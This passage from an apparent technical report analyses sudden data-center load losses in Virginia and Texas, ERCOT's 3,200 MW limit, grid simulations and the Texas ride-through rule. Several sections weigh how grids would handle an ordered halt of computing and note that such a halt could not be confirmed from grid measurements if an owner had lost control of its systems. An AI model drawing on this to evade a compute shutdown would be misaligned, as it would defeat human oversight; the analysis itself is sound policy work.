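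Some news coverage presented the event as a near disaster. Data Center Dynamics' *Virginia narrowly avoided power cuts when 60 data centers dropped off* warned that the surplus power could have tripped equipment and caused blackouts across the state if operators had not acted. Grid Status wrote that the data centers nearly triggered a blackout. McLaughlin's *US data centre boom poses new risk to energy grid operators* described alarm among power company officials.

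NERC concluded that the frequency did not rise enough to cause concern and that the voltage did not reach a level that threatened reliability, though operators had to bring voltage back to the normal range. Dominion told the regulators that switching out capacitors was a normal process, not an emergency procedure.

The measurements support NERC. The 1,500 MW loss of load was smaller than the largest loss of generation that the Eastern Interconnection withstood between 2020 and 2024, which was about 1,900 MW. NERC also mentions no power plant disconnecting in response, which would have been the first sign of a cascade. The claim that blackouts were close depends on what might have happened if operators had not acted, but they had a routine remedy available.

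The safety margin was smaller for voltage than for frequency. Bauer notes that voltage stayed below 1.1 per unit, but it reached 1.07, more than two-thirds of the way from normal to that level. A loss twice as large could have more than doubled the rise if nearby generators had reached their limits for absorbing reactive power.

In 2025, Dominion told the Virginia working group that it was still modeling worst-case load drops to find the point at which the grid could become unstable. NERC limited its reassuring assessment to this place and time, and warned that the risk could increase quickly as data centers grow. Larger losses have followed, including the 3,800 MW in July 2026.

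The FBI also warned the same working group that hostile states might use compromised data centers or cryptocurrency mines to cause outages, and cited the Northern Virginia incidents as evidence that sudden load drops can affect the grid.

### Bringing the load back

After the voltage and frequency settled, the grid still had to take back more than a gigawatt of demand. Reconnecting it all at once would have had the same immediate effect on frequency as losing a large power plant. NERC reported no significant problems with this reconnection but warned that an uncontrolled one could cause them in future.

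Cheerla and Yogarathnam note that a data center running on backup generators typically can't reconnect to the grid until the generators have run for about 20 to 30 minutes. Sites that disconnected in the same second could therefore all return at about the same time. On July 10, many sites had to wait for staff to reconnect them, which probably helped to spread out their return.

Reconnecting the data centers also complicates voltage control. Operators had removed capacitor banks because the lines were lightly loaded. As the data centers came back, the lines would again absorb reactive power, and operators would have to restore the capacitors at about the same pace. If they were too slow, the voltage would sag, possibly far enough to switch some sites back to battery power. NERC therefore recommended that utilities' operating agreements with large customers limit how quickly load can connect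 or reconnect.

### Relevance to an ordered halt

When data centers switch to backup power, the grid loses the same load as it would if they shut down. The July event was therefore a real test of how the Eastern Interconnection handles a sudden loss of about 1,500 MW, and it is better evidence of this than a simulation.

An ordered disconnection would not begin with a series of short circuits, and operators with warning could adjust generators and capacitors first. But the load lost in 2024 was spread over at least 25 substations. Disconnecting a single gigawatt-scale campus would concentrate the loss at one point on the network, where the voltage might rise further even if the total loss were smaller.

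Backup power kept the computers running, so the event provides no evidence about how to stop computation. Cheerla and Yogarathnam point out that measurements at a site's grid connection can't always distinguish a reduction in computing from a transfer to backup power, so an official could not have confirmed a halt by watching the load disappear. NERC learned what had happened on July 10 by asking the data centers' owners. This method would be less dependable if an owner refused to cooperate or had lost control of the system.

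## Larger losses since 2024, including 3,800 MW in July 2026

Just before 8 a.m. on July 22, 2026, data centers in Northern Virginia dropped about 3,800 MW of load from the grid within a minute and a half, two and a half times the load lost in July 2024. PJM called it the largest event of its kind it had experienced. McLaughlin (2026) reported in *Massive disconnect of power roiled largest US electric grid* that a voltage disturbance stretched from Washington, D.C., to Chicago.

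Two weeks later, Wharton and engineers from Dominion presented their findings to PJM's operating committee. Dominion labeled its part preliminary, and its formal root-cause analysis was not due until September.

### A loose conductor

Each phase of the 230 kV line consisted of two conductors side by side. Just outside the Round Table substation, one conductor pulled free of the metal sleeve that anchored it to its supporting structure. Dominion thinks the sleeve had overheated because bolts at the connection were improperly tightened. The company inspected the other bolts on the line and found no problems.

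The loose conductor caused a short circuit between two of the line's three phases, with a current of 28,800 amperes. Circuit breakers isolated it in two or three cycles (at most a twentieth of a second), so this was again a normally cleared fault. The fault was permanent, as in 2024, and the controls made repeated attempts to restore the line. The first was immediate, and the others came 16, 21, 76 and 81 seconds after the original fault, almost exactly as in July 2024. Dominion was evidently still using the same reclosing sequence on at least this line two years later, although NERC had linked the sequence to most of the 2024 loss.

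Dominion recorded the first loss, of 2,970 MW, at 7:56:33. That was eight seconds after the third voltage dip, which suggests that counters set to three dips in a minute again contributed. PJM said only that voltage ride-through performance was the likely cause, and neither it nor Dominion mentioned the counters.

Growth in data-center load and a different type of fault could explain why so much more load dropped off the grid than in 2024. Dominion put the maximum load of its Loudoun County data-center cluster at 4,248 MW and that of its Prince William cluster at 2,186 MW. The July 2026 loss equaled at least 59% of the two combined. The 2026 fault was a short circuit between two phases, which lowers the voltage on both and so disturbs more of a site's equipment than the single-phase fault of 2024 did.

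Dominion also found that one data center fed current into the fault from its own side during three of the attempts. A site can do this if it has generators running or a second connection to the grid. A utility would have to open every such path to isolate a campus.

### The second wave

Voltage dips caused the data centers to disconnect in 2024, but PJM and Dominion attribute part of the 2026 loss to high voltage. When the first 2,970 MW disconnected, the voltage around the remaining data centers jumped, and another 1,099 MW switched to backup power in response.

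Each megawatt lost in the first wave led to the loss of about 0.37 MW more in the second. The second wave worsened the high frequency and high voltage that the first had caused. There was no third wave, presumably because equipment was by then lowering the voltage and the most sensitive sites had already dropped off the grid.

The same thing could happen if a utility disconnected data centers on purpose. If an official ordered 3,000 MW off the grid, 4,000 MW might drop off, and the extra 1,000 MW could belong to companies that had nothing to do with the emergency.

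PJM's explanation is plausible, but the timing doesn't prove it. Dominion recorded the second loss at 7:57:40, ten seconds after the last attempt to restore the line, so the final two voltage dips may have caused some of it. Equipment inside the buildings is another possible cause. Shamseldein, Gao and colleagues (2026) note in *Reliability Impacts of Large Loads* that a site with a working UPS can still cut its demand several seconds after a fault, for example because its cooling equipment fails.

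The recorded times also conflict. PJM's total load had already fallen by 3,779 MW at 7:56:45, almost a minute before Dominion's time for the second loss. Three capacitor banks appear in Dominion's timeline at 7:56:10, one second after the first fault. If they disconnected because of high voltage, some load must have disconnected well before 7:56:33. Logging delays could explain both discrepancies, but the time between the two waves of load loss remains uncertain. High-speed recordings from individual sites would show which disconnected during a voltage dip and which did so when voltage was high.

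How high the voltage rose near the data centers is also unclear. PJM's chart of six 230 kV substations peaks at 244 kV, or 1.06 per unit, but most of the six are some distance from the data centers. A tolerance curve long used by the computer industry allows 1.1 per unit indefinitely, so any site that disconnected below that level was protecting its servers from a voltage they could have withstood. Emanuel Bernabeu, who chairs PJM's operating committee, took this view of the whole event, saying the data centers were disconnecting too early. *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements* (Patel, 2026) reported that in November NERC and PJM each submitted proposals to FERC.

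### Four totals for one event

Dominion's two waves total 4,069 MW. Demand in the Dominion zone fell by 3,869 MW (22%), from 17,448 MW to 13,579 MW. Demand across PJM fell by 3,779 MW (almost 4%), from 99,984 MW to 96,205 MW. *Large Load Risk* (Henry, 2026) gives roughly 3,000 MW, close to the first wave alone.

The first three totals are compatible. Some sites with static UPS systems may have returned to the grid before the second wave disconnected, in which case the sum of the waves would exceed the net loss. Other customers' demand was probably rising, as it usually does at that hour on a summer weekday, which would have hidden part of the drop in the wider totals. The net figure of about 3,800 MW is the best measure of what the grid had to absorb.

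### Restoring balance

Frequency rose throughout the Eastern Interconnection, peaking at 60.092 Hz, but PJM was responsible for correcting the surplus. Operators divide that responsibility using the area control error (ACE), which compares a region's actual exports with its scheduled exports and adjusts for the support the region is expected to give the rest of the interconnection when frequency is off target. A positive value means the region is producing too much. PJM's ACE went from −246 MW to +3,928 MW in a minute.

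Much of the surplus flowed out of the region, and PJM's net exports jumped from 2,119 MW to 5,304 MW in 30 seconds. This happened because generators elsewhere in the East had cut their output in response to the high frequency, while most of PJM's were still producing power for the load that had disconnected. PJM reported no significant effects on reliability, but the same jump could have been a problem if the lines to neighboring regions had already been close to their limits.

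PJM then ordered its own power plants to reduce output, and its ACE returned to the permitted range in nine minutes, within the 30 that NERC's standard allows. Henry says the return to normal took longer than usual because the change in power flow was so large.

Automatic protection disconnected some capacitor banks when the voltage was too high, and operators removed others by hand. Dominion's timeline includes six banks. Operators also switched in two reactors, which are large coils that absorb reactive power, the second less than four minutes after the first fault. In Dominion's examples, power plants close to the data centers also absorbed 266 MVAr, and plants further away absorbed 150 MVAr.

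The data centers brought their load back within 30 minutes, compared with hours in 2024. Once a site starts its generators, it typically has to stay on them for about half an hour, so many sites probably started theirs.

### The same line twice in 2025

Between the two July events, Virginia had two other losses of more than a gigawatt. On February 17, 2025, a tree struck a 230 kV line, and data centers switched to backup power. PJM puts the loss at about 1,500 MW, while Dominion told the Virginia State Corporation Commission's working group that it was 1,800 MW. Dominion also told the group that voltage spiked at multiple substations and that operators again disconnected capacitor banks.

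On June 19, another fault hit the same line. About 1,300 MW of load at 20 sites switched to backup power, but all of it returned to the grid within 20 to 90 seconds. Dominion credits the improvement to settings changes the data centers made after working with the utility.

The two faults are about as close to a controlled experiment as a working grid is likely to offer, but they may not have been equally severe. Dominion also says that voltage quickly returned to normal in June. If the line had fewer failed reclosing attempts that day, dip counters would have registered fewer dips, whatever their settings.

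The new settings shortened the loss but did not prevent it. The grid still lost 1,300 MW of load at once, so the initial effect on frequency and voltage was the same as if the sites had stayed disconnected for hours. Shamseldein and colleagues argue that a brief drop in load during a deep voltage dip can even help the grid, and that the main concern is whether the load then returns predictably. When it returns quickly, operators don't have to disconnect capacitors that they would soon need again. But a gigawatt of demand then reappears in about a minute, before operators can do much about it.

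NERC wrote in a September 2025 alert that several disturbances, most of them in 2024 or 2025, had involved unexpected load reductions of more than 1,000 MW by large customers.

### Texas, December 2022

The largest sudden loss of load in Texas in recent years was similar in size to the Virginia event of July 2024, but data centers had little to do with it. At 3:50 a.m. on December 7, 2022, several faults occurred on 138 kV lines near Odessa, in the oil fields of West Texas. A circuit breaker failed, so one fault lasted 19 cycles (almost a third of a second), about as long as all six dips in July 2024 combined.

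Voltage stayed low long enough to knock out many kinds of equipment. *ERCOT Large Load Loss/Reduction Events 2020-2024* (Gravois, 2025) reports that more than 370 customers together cut about 1,560 MW. Oil and gas sites were the largest group, with 24 of them losing about 420 MW. Ten large electronic loads, all cryptocurrency mines as far as ERCOT knew, lost about 162 MW, or about a tenth of the total. *ERCOT Perspective on Large Load Modeling Needs* (Conto, 2025) rounds the total loss to 1,600 MW.

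Frequency rose to 60.235 Hz and took about twelve and a half minutes to return to normal. Two power plants producing 112 MW also disconnected, which slightly reduced the surplus.

The cause was unlike any in Virginia, where protective equipment cleared every fault on time. But frequency elsewhere in Texas would have risen by the same amount if 1,560 MW of data centers had disconnected instead of pumps and compressors. The event is therefore the best available measurement of how the Texas grid responds to a sudden loss of load on this scale.

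### Cryptocurrency mines

Texas has much more experience with smaller losses. In a January 2026 review, summarized by Wharton (2026) in *NERC Lessons Learned / Incident Reviews*, NERC found that cryptocurrency mines had dropped between 17% and 95% of their load in 26 events after normally cleared faults. The mines typically disconnected when the voltage fell to about 0.7 per unit. RTO Insider's *NERC Report Discusses Crypto Ride-through in Texas* (2026) dates the events in the review's chart to between January 2023 and September 2025. Grid operators had expected the mines to stay fully connected, according to Texas RE's *Considering Voltage-Sensitive Crypto Load Reductions*.

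Most mines have no UPS or backup generators. An interruption costs a miner some income but loses no customer's data, so the owner has little reason to pay for batteries. When a mine drops off the grid, its computers stop. That makes the Texas events closer to a real halt of computing than anything that has happened in Virginia, though the largest loss Gravois lists was only 432 MW. The mines also come back in several steps, so their load returns gradually.

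The amount of load lost depended heavily on the type of fault. In March 2024, a single-phase fault lowered the voltage on one phase to about 0.56 per unit at three mines in Central Texas, and they cut 23% of their combined load. In May, a fault on all three phases lowered the voltage to 0.54 per unit, and the same mines cut 63%. Wharton's summary warns that better settings and equipment are unlikely to solve the problem for faults that involve more than one phase, as the July 2026 fault in Virginia did.

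In one part of Far West Texas, three mines repeatedly shed their entire load during faults in which a fourth mine nearby lost about a fifth of its load. Gravois suspects that the three have protection that disconnects them when the phases become unbalanced.

Other grids have had smaller losses. An ERCOT engineer listed several in slides from CIGRE USNC (2025), the US branch of an international association of grid engineers. The list includes three losses in Ireland, the largest 321 MW, and two in the territory of the utility AEP, at sites of 68 and 80 MW. The Irish grid is roughly a tenth the size of the Texas grid, so losing 321 MW there is comparable to losing more than 3,000 MW in Texas as a share of demand.

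### Comparing the losses

The last column of the table divides the load lost by the rise in frequency, assuming each event started at exactly 60 Hz. A higher number means the grid is harder to disturb.

| Event | Load lost (MW) | Peak frequency (Hz) | Peak voltage (per unit) | Recovery | MW per 0.1 Hz |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Texas, December 7, 2022 | about 1,560 | 60.235 | — | Frequency normal in 12.5 minutes | 660 |
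| Virginia, July 10, 2024 | about 1,500 | 60.047 | 1.07 | Frequency normal in about 4 minutes | 3,190 |
| Virginia, February 17, 2025 | 1,500 to 1,800 | — | — | — | — |
| Virginia, June 19, 2025 | about 1,300 | — | — | Load back in 20 to 90 seconds | — |
| Virginia, July 22, 2026 | about 3,800 | 60.092 | up to 1.06 at six charted substations | ACE within limits in 9 minutes, load back within 30 | 4,110 |

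Nearly equal load losses raised the frequency five times as much in Texas (0.235 Hz) as in the East (0.047 Hz). Part of the difference is due to the time of day, since the Texas event happened before dawn and the Virginia event happened on a summer evening.

The starting frequency, which drifts by a few hundredths of a hertz all day, could change the results for the East considerably. If it had been 59.98 Hz before the July 2026 loss, the rise would have been 0.112 Hz and the response about 3,370 MW per 0.1 Hz, close to the 2024 value. The same correction would lower the Texas response only from 660 to 610 MW per 0.1 Hz.

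Even so, the frequency in the East rose only a little more than half as much in July 2026 as its average response to power plant failures in 2024 would suggest. That average implies a peak of about 60.18 Hz for a loss of this size. The most likely reason for the smaller rise is that the data centers disconnected over at least half a minute, whereas a failing power plant's output is lost all at once. Generators therefore had time to cut their output between one group of data centers and the next. If only the first 2,970 MW had disconnected when the frequency peaked, the response was 3,230 MW per 0.1 Hz, almost the same as in the 2024 data-center loss. If a utility opened every breaker at the same moment, generators would not have that time, and the frequency would probably rise further than it did in July 2026 for the same number of megawatts.

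With its average 2024 response, the Texas grid would have peaked at about 60.20 Hz after the December 2022 loss, slightly below the actual peak. If Texas lost 3,800 MW of load and responded as it did in December 2022, the frequency would reach about 60.57 Hz, compared with about 60.37 Hz with the stronger response of 2025. Both estimates assume that no power plants or other customers disconnect.

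### The hours and places not yet tested

No recorded loss of data-center load has caused a blackout. That alone is weak evidence that such losses are safe, because Virginia has had only four of more than a gigawatt. Even if each had carried a one-in-three chance of causing a blackout, there would have been about a 20% chance that none of them did. The frequency measurements are more reassuring, since frequency in the East has never come close to the levels calculated for Texas, but they describe the grid only at the hours when the losses occurred.

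Both Virginia events with published frequency peaks happened in July. On the morning of July 22, 2026, demand in the Dominion zone was at 69% of its record, and plenty of power plants could reduce their output. The same loss would be harder for the grid to absorb on a mild spring night, when far fewer generators are running.

The loss could have reached about 6,400 MW if both of Dominion's main clusters had been at their maximum load and every site had disconnected. The clusters may never peak at the same time, but both are still growing.

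Texas has never lost a gigawatt of data-center or cryptocurrency-mining load at once. Gravois estimated in May 2025 that a three-phase fault on a 345 kV line in Far West Texas could remove 1,000 MW or more of large loads when consumption there was high. About 2,040 MW of large load was already operating in the area, and another 3,500 MW had approval or was under review.

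## Simulations of how much load a grid can lose at once

Since Texas has never lost a gigawatt of data-center load at once, ERCOT has used simulations to study what would happen. Its engineers estimated that the grid could safely absorb a sudden loss of up to 3,200 MW. They also estimated that a single short circuit could disconnect almost twice that much load if every approved site were running at full power.

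### How ERCOT set the limit

ERCOT searched its records for a moment when the grid was poorly placed to handle a surplus of power. According to ERCOT's *FAQ*, which answers companies' questions, the engineers considered inertia and how much further the plants and batteries then running could reduce their output. The two rarely reach their lowest points together, because the wind and solar farms that displace heavy generators can cut their output. The engineers therefore chose 2:47 a.m. on March 12, 2024, the moment with the least room to turn generation down, at a moderate level of inertia.

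The engineers simulated the grid as it stood at that minute, including any outages, and left out anything built since. Batteries provided 582 MW of the room to reduce output. The engineers also assumed the lost load would stay off, although sites with a static UPS can return within seconds.

The simulations used a frequency ceiling of 60.4 Hz, according to Grid Monitor's *09/19/2025 ERCOT LLWG Meeting Summary* (2025), an outside account of a meeting where ERCOT discussed the work. That presumably leaves a margin below the frequencies at which power plants start to disconnect. ERCOT's operations staff put the largest acceptable loss of load at 2,600 MW, and its planners adopted that number in *Status Update Effectiveness of Transmission Upgrades Load Loss* (2025).

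The December 2022 disturbance in West Texas provides a rough check on ERCOT's simulation. If the frequency had kept rising in proportion to the load lost that night, it would have reached 60.4 Hz at about 2,650 MW, very close to ERCOT's result. The simulated night differed from the actual one in many ways, so some of the agreement is luck, but the simulation is at least consistent with the best measurement available.

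ERCOT later raised the limit to 3,200 MW. ERCOT's *NOGRR Comments* (March 11, 2026) attribute the increase to the frequency response of batteries. On a night when few batteries had room to charge, the true limit might be closer to the old one.

During most hours, the grid could probably withstand losing more than 3,200 MW of load at once. With the average frequency response of 2025, a loss of that size would raise the frequency to about 60.31 Hz. A larger loss would not necessarily cause a blackout, but ERCOT says that beyond the limit, frequency or voltage could become unstable and power plants could disconnect in a cascade.

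The limit applies equally to ordered disconnections and accidents because it depends on how much load is lost, whatever the cause. The 3,800 MW lost in Virginia in July 2026 would have exceeded it.

### Four groups of sites above the limit

ERCOT's early estimates of how much load one fault could disconnect were below the limit. In 2025, it modeled 3,055 MW of data centers and cryptocurrency mines in West Texas and found that a three-phase fault at certain locations could disconnect 1,500 to 2,500 MW, depending on the sites' protection settings.

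A year later, *Final Ad Hoc Interim Voltage Ride-Through Assessment for Large Loads* (Cheng, 2026) covered about 20 GW of large loads, more than six times the amount studied before. This included eight planned sites due to connect before July. ERCOT simulated a normally cleared three-phase fault at 147 points on the network, 137 at 345 kV and the rest at 138 kV. It found four groups of sites, each of which could lose more than 3,200 MW.

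| Group | Approved capacity (MW) | Simulated loss (MW) | Share lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| North and north-central Texas, first group | 6,684 | 5,957 | 89% |
| North and north-central Texas, second group | 6,510 | 5,791 | 89% |
| Mainly West Texas, first group | 5,760 | 5,438 | 94% |
| Mainly West Texas, second group | 6,141 | 5,914 | 96% |

The approved capacities add up to about 25 GW, more than the total ERCOT studied. Some sites must therefore belong to more than one group, so the four losses can't be added together.

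If the frequency rose in proportion to the lost load, losing 5,957 MW would raise it to about 60.6 Hz with the average response of 2025, or about 60.9 Hz with the weaker response of December 2022. Both are well above ERCOT's ceiling, and the estimates don't account for power plants disconnecting as the frequency rises.

None of the groups was drawing 3,200 MW when ERCOT published the results. *Interim LL VRT Assessment Update* (Cheng and Huang, 2026) reported in June that ERCOT was tracking each group's consumption and preparing plans with the utilities that own the lines. If a group approaches 3,200 MW, ERCOT may impose an interconnection reliability operating limit, which operators must respect because exceeding it could destabilize the grid or start a cascade of outages. That could mean ordering sites to use less power so that no single fault could remove more than 3,200 MW of load.

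ERCOT now also requires every planned large load to go through a quarterly stability study before it can draw power, according to its *Results of Final Ad Hoc Interim VRT Assessment for Large Loads* (2026). If the study shows that a site could push a loss of load above 3,200 MW, the site can connect only once a suitable operating limit is in place.

### How realistic the simulated losses are

The biggest exaggeration probably comes from modeling every site at its full approved capacity. ERCOT did this because owners' schedules for increasing consumption aren't binding. But Gravois reported in May 2025 that large loads approved to draw 6,779 MW had never drawn more than 3,352 MW at the same time, just under half. At that ratio, the largest of the four simulated losses would shrink to about 2,950 MW, below the limit.

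Still, each group would exceed the limit once its sites drew 54% to 59% of the amount ERCOT modeled, depending on the group. New data centers draw more power over months or years as their owners install servers, so the ratio may have been low in 2025 partly because the sites were new.

Protection settings are another source of uncertainty. ERCOT's *Large Load Stability Studies Whitepaper* (2025) tells engineers studying a new site to assume conservative settings for other electronic loads nearby unless someone has justified better ones. ERCOT also warned owners that it might make conservative assumptions about any site whose data arrived late. In the simulations for May 2026, nearly all of each group's load disconnected. By comparison, the Central Texas cryptocurrency mines that Gravois studied lost about two-thirds of their consumption in each of two three-phase faults in 2024.

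ERCOT has few ways to replace these assumptions with facts. Gravois suspects that some sites have internal protection that ERCOT can't see and that its models omit. *ERCOT Large Load Modeling Requirements and Model Quality Test* (Kang, 2026) notes that the industry has no standard model for computing loads, and that the general model engineers use for ordinary customers doesn't capture how computing loads behave. As a stopgap, ERCOT suggests modeling a data center as two separate loads, for example 30% cooling and 70% electronics.

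A proposed ERCOT rule would require owners to test their models against simulated voltage dips and, for computing sites, to compare the UPS model with real hardware. Manufacturers would generally do the hardware test once for each equipment family. That test could catch a bad UPS model, but not settings that a technician changed after installation. Owners would therefore also have to attest, before connecting, that the settings in the field matched the data they had submitted.

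The largest loss from voltage-sensitive computing in Texas was only 432 MW when ERCOT was asked about it. ERCOT attributes this to the lack of a recent three-phase fault on the 345 kV network near many such sites. That is a fair explanation, since most faults involve only one phase. The July 2026 loss in Virginia also makes the simulations more believable, because a single line fault involving only two phases removed about 3,800 MW.

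### Strengthening the grid

ERCOT tested whether new equipment on the transmission network could keep the data centers connected. Kang (2025), in *Status Updates*, simulated the 2030–31 Texas grid with 15.2 GW of large computing load, about three-quarters of it in western Texas. In these simulations, a site disconnected and did not reconnect if its voltage stayed below 0.7 per unit for 20 milliseconds.

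The engineers simulated faults at more than 370 points and then studied about 30 representative events in detail. Fifteen of those disconnected more than 2,600 MW, the limit at the time. The table shows the event with the largest loss and another that proved harder to fix.

| Change to the simulated grid | Largest event (MW lost) | Harder event (MW lost) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6,452 | 5,152 |
| 5 more synchronous condensers | 6,451 | 5,151 |
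| 152 E-STATCOMs | 2,428 | 4,844 |
| 387 E-STATCOMs | 2,428 | 2,690 |
| Sites wait 70 milliseconds before disconnecting | 0 | 0 |

A synchronous condenser is a large spinning machine, like a generator without a turbine, that supports voltage and adds inertia. Adding five made almost no difference in either event. An E-STATCOM does a similar job with power electronics and stored energy. The 387 in the most extreme case had a combined rating of 77,400 MVAr, numerically not far below the state's record demand in megawatts. Even then, the load loss exceeded 2,600 MW in four of the 15 events, although it never exceeded the later limit of 3,200 MW. Kang describes the quantities as "absurd" in the slides.

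Equipment of this kind has trouble preventing the dip because a short circuit pulls down the voltage around it almost instantly. New power lines make the grid stronger overall, but they also bring data centers electrically closer to faults elsewhere, so the dips from those faults weaken less before reaching the data centers.

Waiting 70 milliseconds worked because circuit breakers on these lines normally clear a fault sooner than that, so the voltage recovers before the site's timer runs out. The same delay would have outlasted each of the six voltage dips in Virginia in July 2024, although sites that count dips might still have disconnected after the third.

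The same result is a reason for caution about the forecasts. Assuming that sites wait an extra 50 milliseconds before disconnecting reduced the simulated loss from 6,452 MW to zero. Unless ERCOT knows how long real sites wait, it can't know whether a particular fault would cause a large loss of load or none.

ERCOT also considered paying for a reserve that would quickly cut generation or increase consumption when the frequency rose. Huang (2026), in *PGRR 122 Reliability Performance Criteria for Loss of Load*, concluded that it would not be effective. One likely reason is that, with losses of up to about 6,000 MW and a limit of 3,200 MW, ERCOT would need to keep about 2,800 MW of this reserve available. The reserve also would not stop the data centers from disconnecting or the voltage from rising around them.

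### A cap of 1,000 MW per connection

A site that can ride through any voltage dip still loses power if the fault is on the line that feeds it, because the breakers that isolate the fault also disconnect the site. To limit these losses, ERCOT adopted a separate rule in May 2025. Projects that submitted their connection studies on or after June 1, 2025 may not connect in a way that lets a single failure cut off more than 1,000 MW. The rule also covers the loss of two circuits that share towers.

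A developer can still build a 2,000 MW campus, but has to divide its supply so that no single failure disconnects more than half the load. Existing sites and earlier projects are exempt, according to Huang.

A single fault can cause both kinds of loss, cutting off one campus directly while the voltage dip makes others disconnect. Under a preliminary method that Cheng presented, ERCOT would lower a group's limit to allow for this. If the fault could cut off an 800 MW campus with good ride-through, the more sensitive sites around it could together draw only 2,400 MW.

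ERCOT also wants to write the 3,200 MW limit into its planning rules. Under the proposal Huang described in June 2026, planners who found a possible loss above the limit would first look for a grid upgrade costing less than $200 million. If there were none, ERCOT or the utility could allow a new site less load than requested, or operators could curtail consumption in real time. The proposal was still under discussion.

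### What the Texas ride-through rule requires

ERCOT concluded that data centers had to become less sensitive. Its rule, NOGRR282, sets how long a site must stay connected at each voltage level. The Public Utility Commission of Texas approved it on July 9, 2026, and it took effect on August 1. In a February 2026 draft (ERCOT, 2026), the rule covers sites with a peak demand of at least 75 MW where computing makes up at least half of demand.

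ERCOT's *PUCT Report* (2026) contains the approved values. The voltage is the one at the point where the site receives power from the grid.

| Voltage (per unit) | Minimum time the site must ride through |
|---|---|
| Above 1.20 | None |
| Above 1.10, up to 1.20 | 1 second |
| 0.90 to 1.10 | No time limit |
| 0.80 to just below 0.90 | 2 seconds |
| 0.50 to just below 0.80 | 0.5 seconds |
| 0.35 to just below 0.50 | 0.25 seconds |
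| Below 0.35 | 0.15 seconds |

When the voltage is between 0.8 and 0.9 per unit, a site may stay connected but reduce its consumption in proportion to the dip. In deeper dips it may cut more, and many sites may briefly stop drawing power. Within two seconds of the voltage recovering to 0.9 per unit, the site must be back to at least 90% of its consumption before the dip. Cooling equipment may drop out if the voltage falls below 0.35 per unit.

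Sites must also tolerate frequencies from 58.8 to 61.2 Hz indefinitely, and from 57.5 to 63 Hz for 299 seconds. ERCOT originally proposed an upper limit of 61.8 Hz but accepted a higher one because, under the lower limit, a large load loss could raise the frequency enough to make more computing sites disconnect, which would raise it further.

All six dips in Virginia in July 2024 were shallow and short enough that this rule would have required a site to ride through them. Counters that disconnect sites after several dips kept most of the load off that day, and draft text in ERCOT's *NOGRR Comments* (2026) of March 27 also bans sites from disconnecting merely because of such a count. If a site's equipment makes a counter unavoidable, the site must tolerate at least six dips in 90 seconds, just enough to cover the reclosing sequence behind both July losses in Virginia.

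High voltage also contributed to the July 2026 event, and the draft is more lenient about it. Until 2028, a site may disconnect if the voltage stays above 1.08 per unit for five seconds and the site needs to protect sensitive equipment. A first wave of disconnections in Texas could therefore still lead to a second until then, if it pushed the voltage that high.

ERCOT doesn't fine a site for its first failure. The owner has 90 days to find the cause and another 90 to propose a fix, Utility Dive reported, and ERCOT's text then allows 180 days to carry it out. If ERCOT decides that a site poses an imminent risk to the grid, it may order the site to disconnect until the owner has solved the problem, as E&E News' *Texas approves grid standards to keep data centers online* also reported. ERCOT can use this power only to protect reliability.

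### The industry's objections

The Data Center Coalition argued in February 2026 that ERCOT was singling out data centers and cryptocurrency mines, even though other large customers had also dropped off the grid. ERCOT replied that ordinary factories mostly ride through voltage dips that make computing sites disconnect. It had seen such sites lose all or most of their load when a distant fault pushed the voltage just below 0.7 or 0.8 per unit for more than 20 milliseconds.

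ERCOT acknowledged that every site in its own records of such events was a cryptocurrency mine. For conventional and AI data centers, it relied on events elsewhere and on confirmation that these sites could be similarly sensitive to three-phase faults. The Virginia losses, all from data centers, largely fill this gap in the evidence.

The coalition also doubted that data centers could meet the requirements with equipment available today. E&E News' *Texas advances major grid rules for data centers* reported warnings from the industry's supporters that redesigning sites would cost billions of dollars and take years. ERCOT said two UPS manufacturers, Eaton and Vertiv, had confirmed that their equipment could be used to comply. Manufacturers have an interest in selling new equipment, but they are also likely to know what it can do. ERCOT added that several developers had described designs that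 met or nearly met the requirements.

Another request was to apply the rule only to the part of a site that has backup power. ERCOT refused, because the grid loses the same number of megawatts whether or not the servers have batteries.

In March, ERCOT and the coalition bargained over specific limits. ERCOT halved the time sites must tolerate high voltage, from two seconds to one, though the coalition had asked for half a second. ERCOT also let sites draw up to 150% of their normal maximum current during a voltage dip, instead of 125%, which makes it easier for them to keep running at low voltage. It exempted cooling equipment during the deepest dips.

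The coalition wanted to cut the time that sites must endure those deepest dips from 0.15 seconds to 0.02, but ERCOT refused. Breakers take longer than 0.02 seconds to clear even a normal fault, so the change would have let sites near a fault disconnect in the situations the rule is meant to cover.

The exemption date had the largest effect on the size of the risk. Sites that were already running by November 14, 2025 don't have to comply, nor do many that had signed and funded their connection agreements by then. The coalition first asked to move the date to January 2027, then to June 30, 2026. ERCOT replied that between November and March it had approved studies for another 3,584 MW of large load, which is more than the 3,200 MW limit. A later date could have exempted much of that load.

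The Texas Industrial Energy Consumers and the Texas Blockchain Council, which also opposed the rule, argued that ERCOT's authority did not extend to customers. The Industrial Energy Consumers proposed replacing "requirements" with "guidance." Some companies also called the rule retroactive. ERCOT's lawyer rejected both arguments in its *NOGRR Comments* (2026) of April 24, and ERCOT's board backed the rule unanimously in June.

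### Simulations with the rule in force

ERCOT repeated its simulations of the 2030–31 grid, this time with data centers that could ride through voltage dips roughly as the rule requires. *Status Update* (Kang, December 2025) reported that all of these data centers stayed connected during the most serious faults, including the 30 or so events that had disconnected as much as 6,452 MW in the earlier study.

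The sites could still stop drawing power for a moment, and Kang tested how low the voltage should fall before they may do so. In one severe fault, 7,251 MW paused with a threshold of 0.8 per unit, 3,100 MW with a threshold of 0.5, and 1,750 MW with a threshold of 0.2. The frequency swung more with the highest threshold, but the voltage behaved much the same in all three cases. The rule therefore calls for sites to keep drawing some power down to 0.5 per unit, although sites that secure their connection agreements before 2028 are exempt if their equipment can't do this.

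In a follow-up in *Status Update*, Kang (2026) compared sites that came back within one second with sites that took two. The grid recovered well either way, but its frequency changed more gently with the slower return, presumably because demand rose less abruptly.

These results are encouraging, but the simulated conditions were favorable. Kang's low-inertia case had about 174,000 MW·s of inertia, well above the actual 2025 low of 118,300 MW·s. The charts also cover only ten seconds, which is too short to include the full reclosing sequences that caused problems in Virginia.

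Kang modeled every computing site in the study region as having ride-through capability, but many real sites won't have it. By November 2025, ERCOT had approved planning studies for 22,073 MW of large load, much of which could qualify for an exemption from the ride-through rule. None of the sites in the four groups that exceed the limit meets the rule's requirements. The rule should slow the growth of the problem but leaves most of the existing problem in place. ERCOT says it may sometimes ask exempt sites that can't ride through disturbances to use less power.

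### Whether data centers can comply

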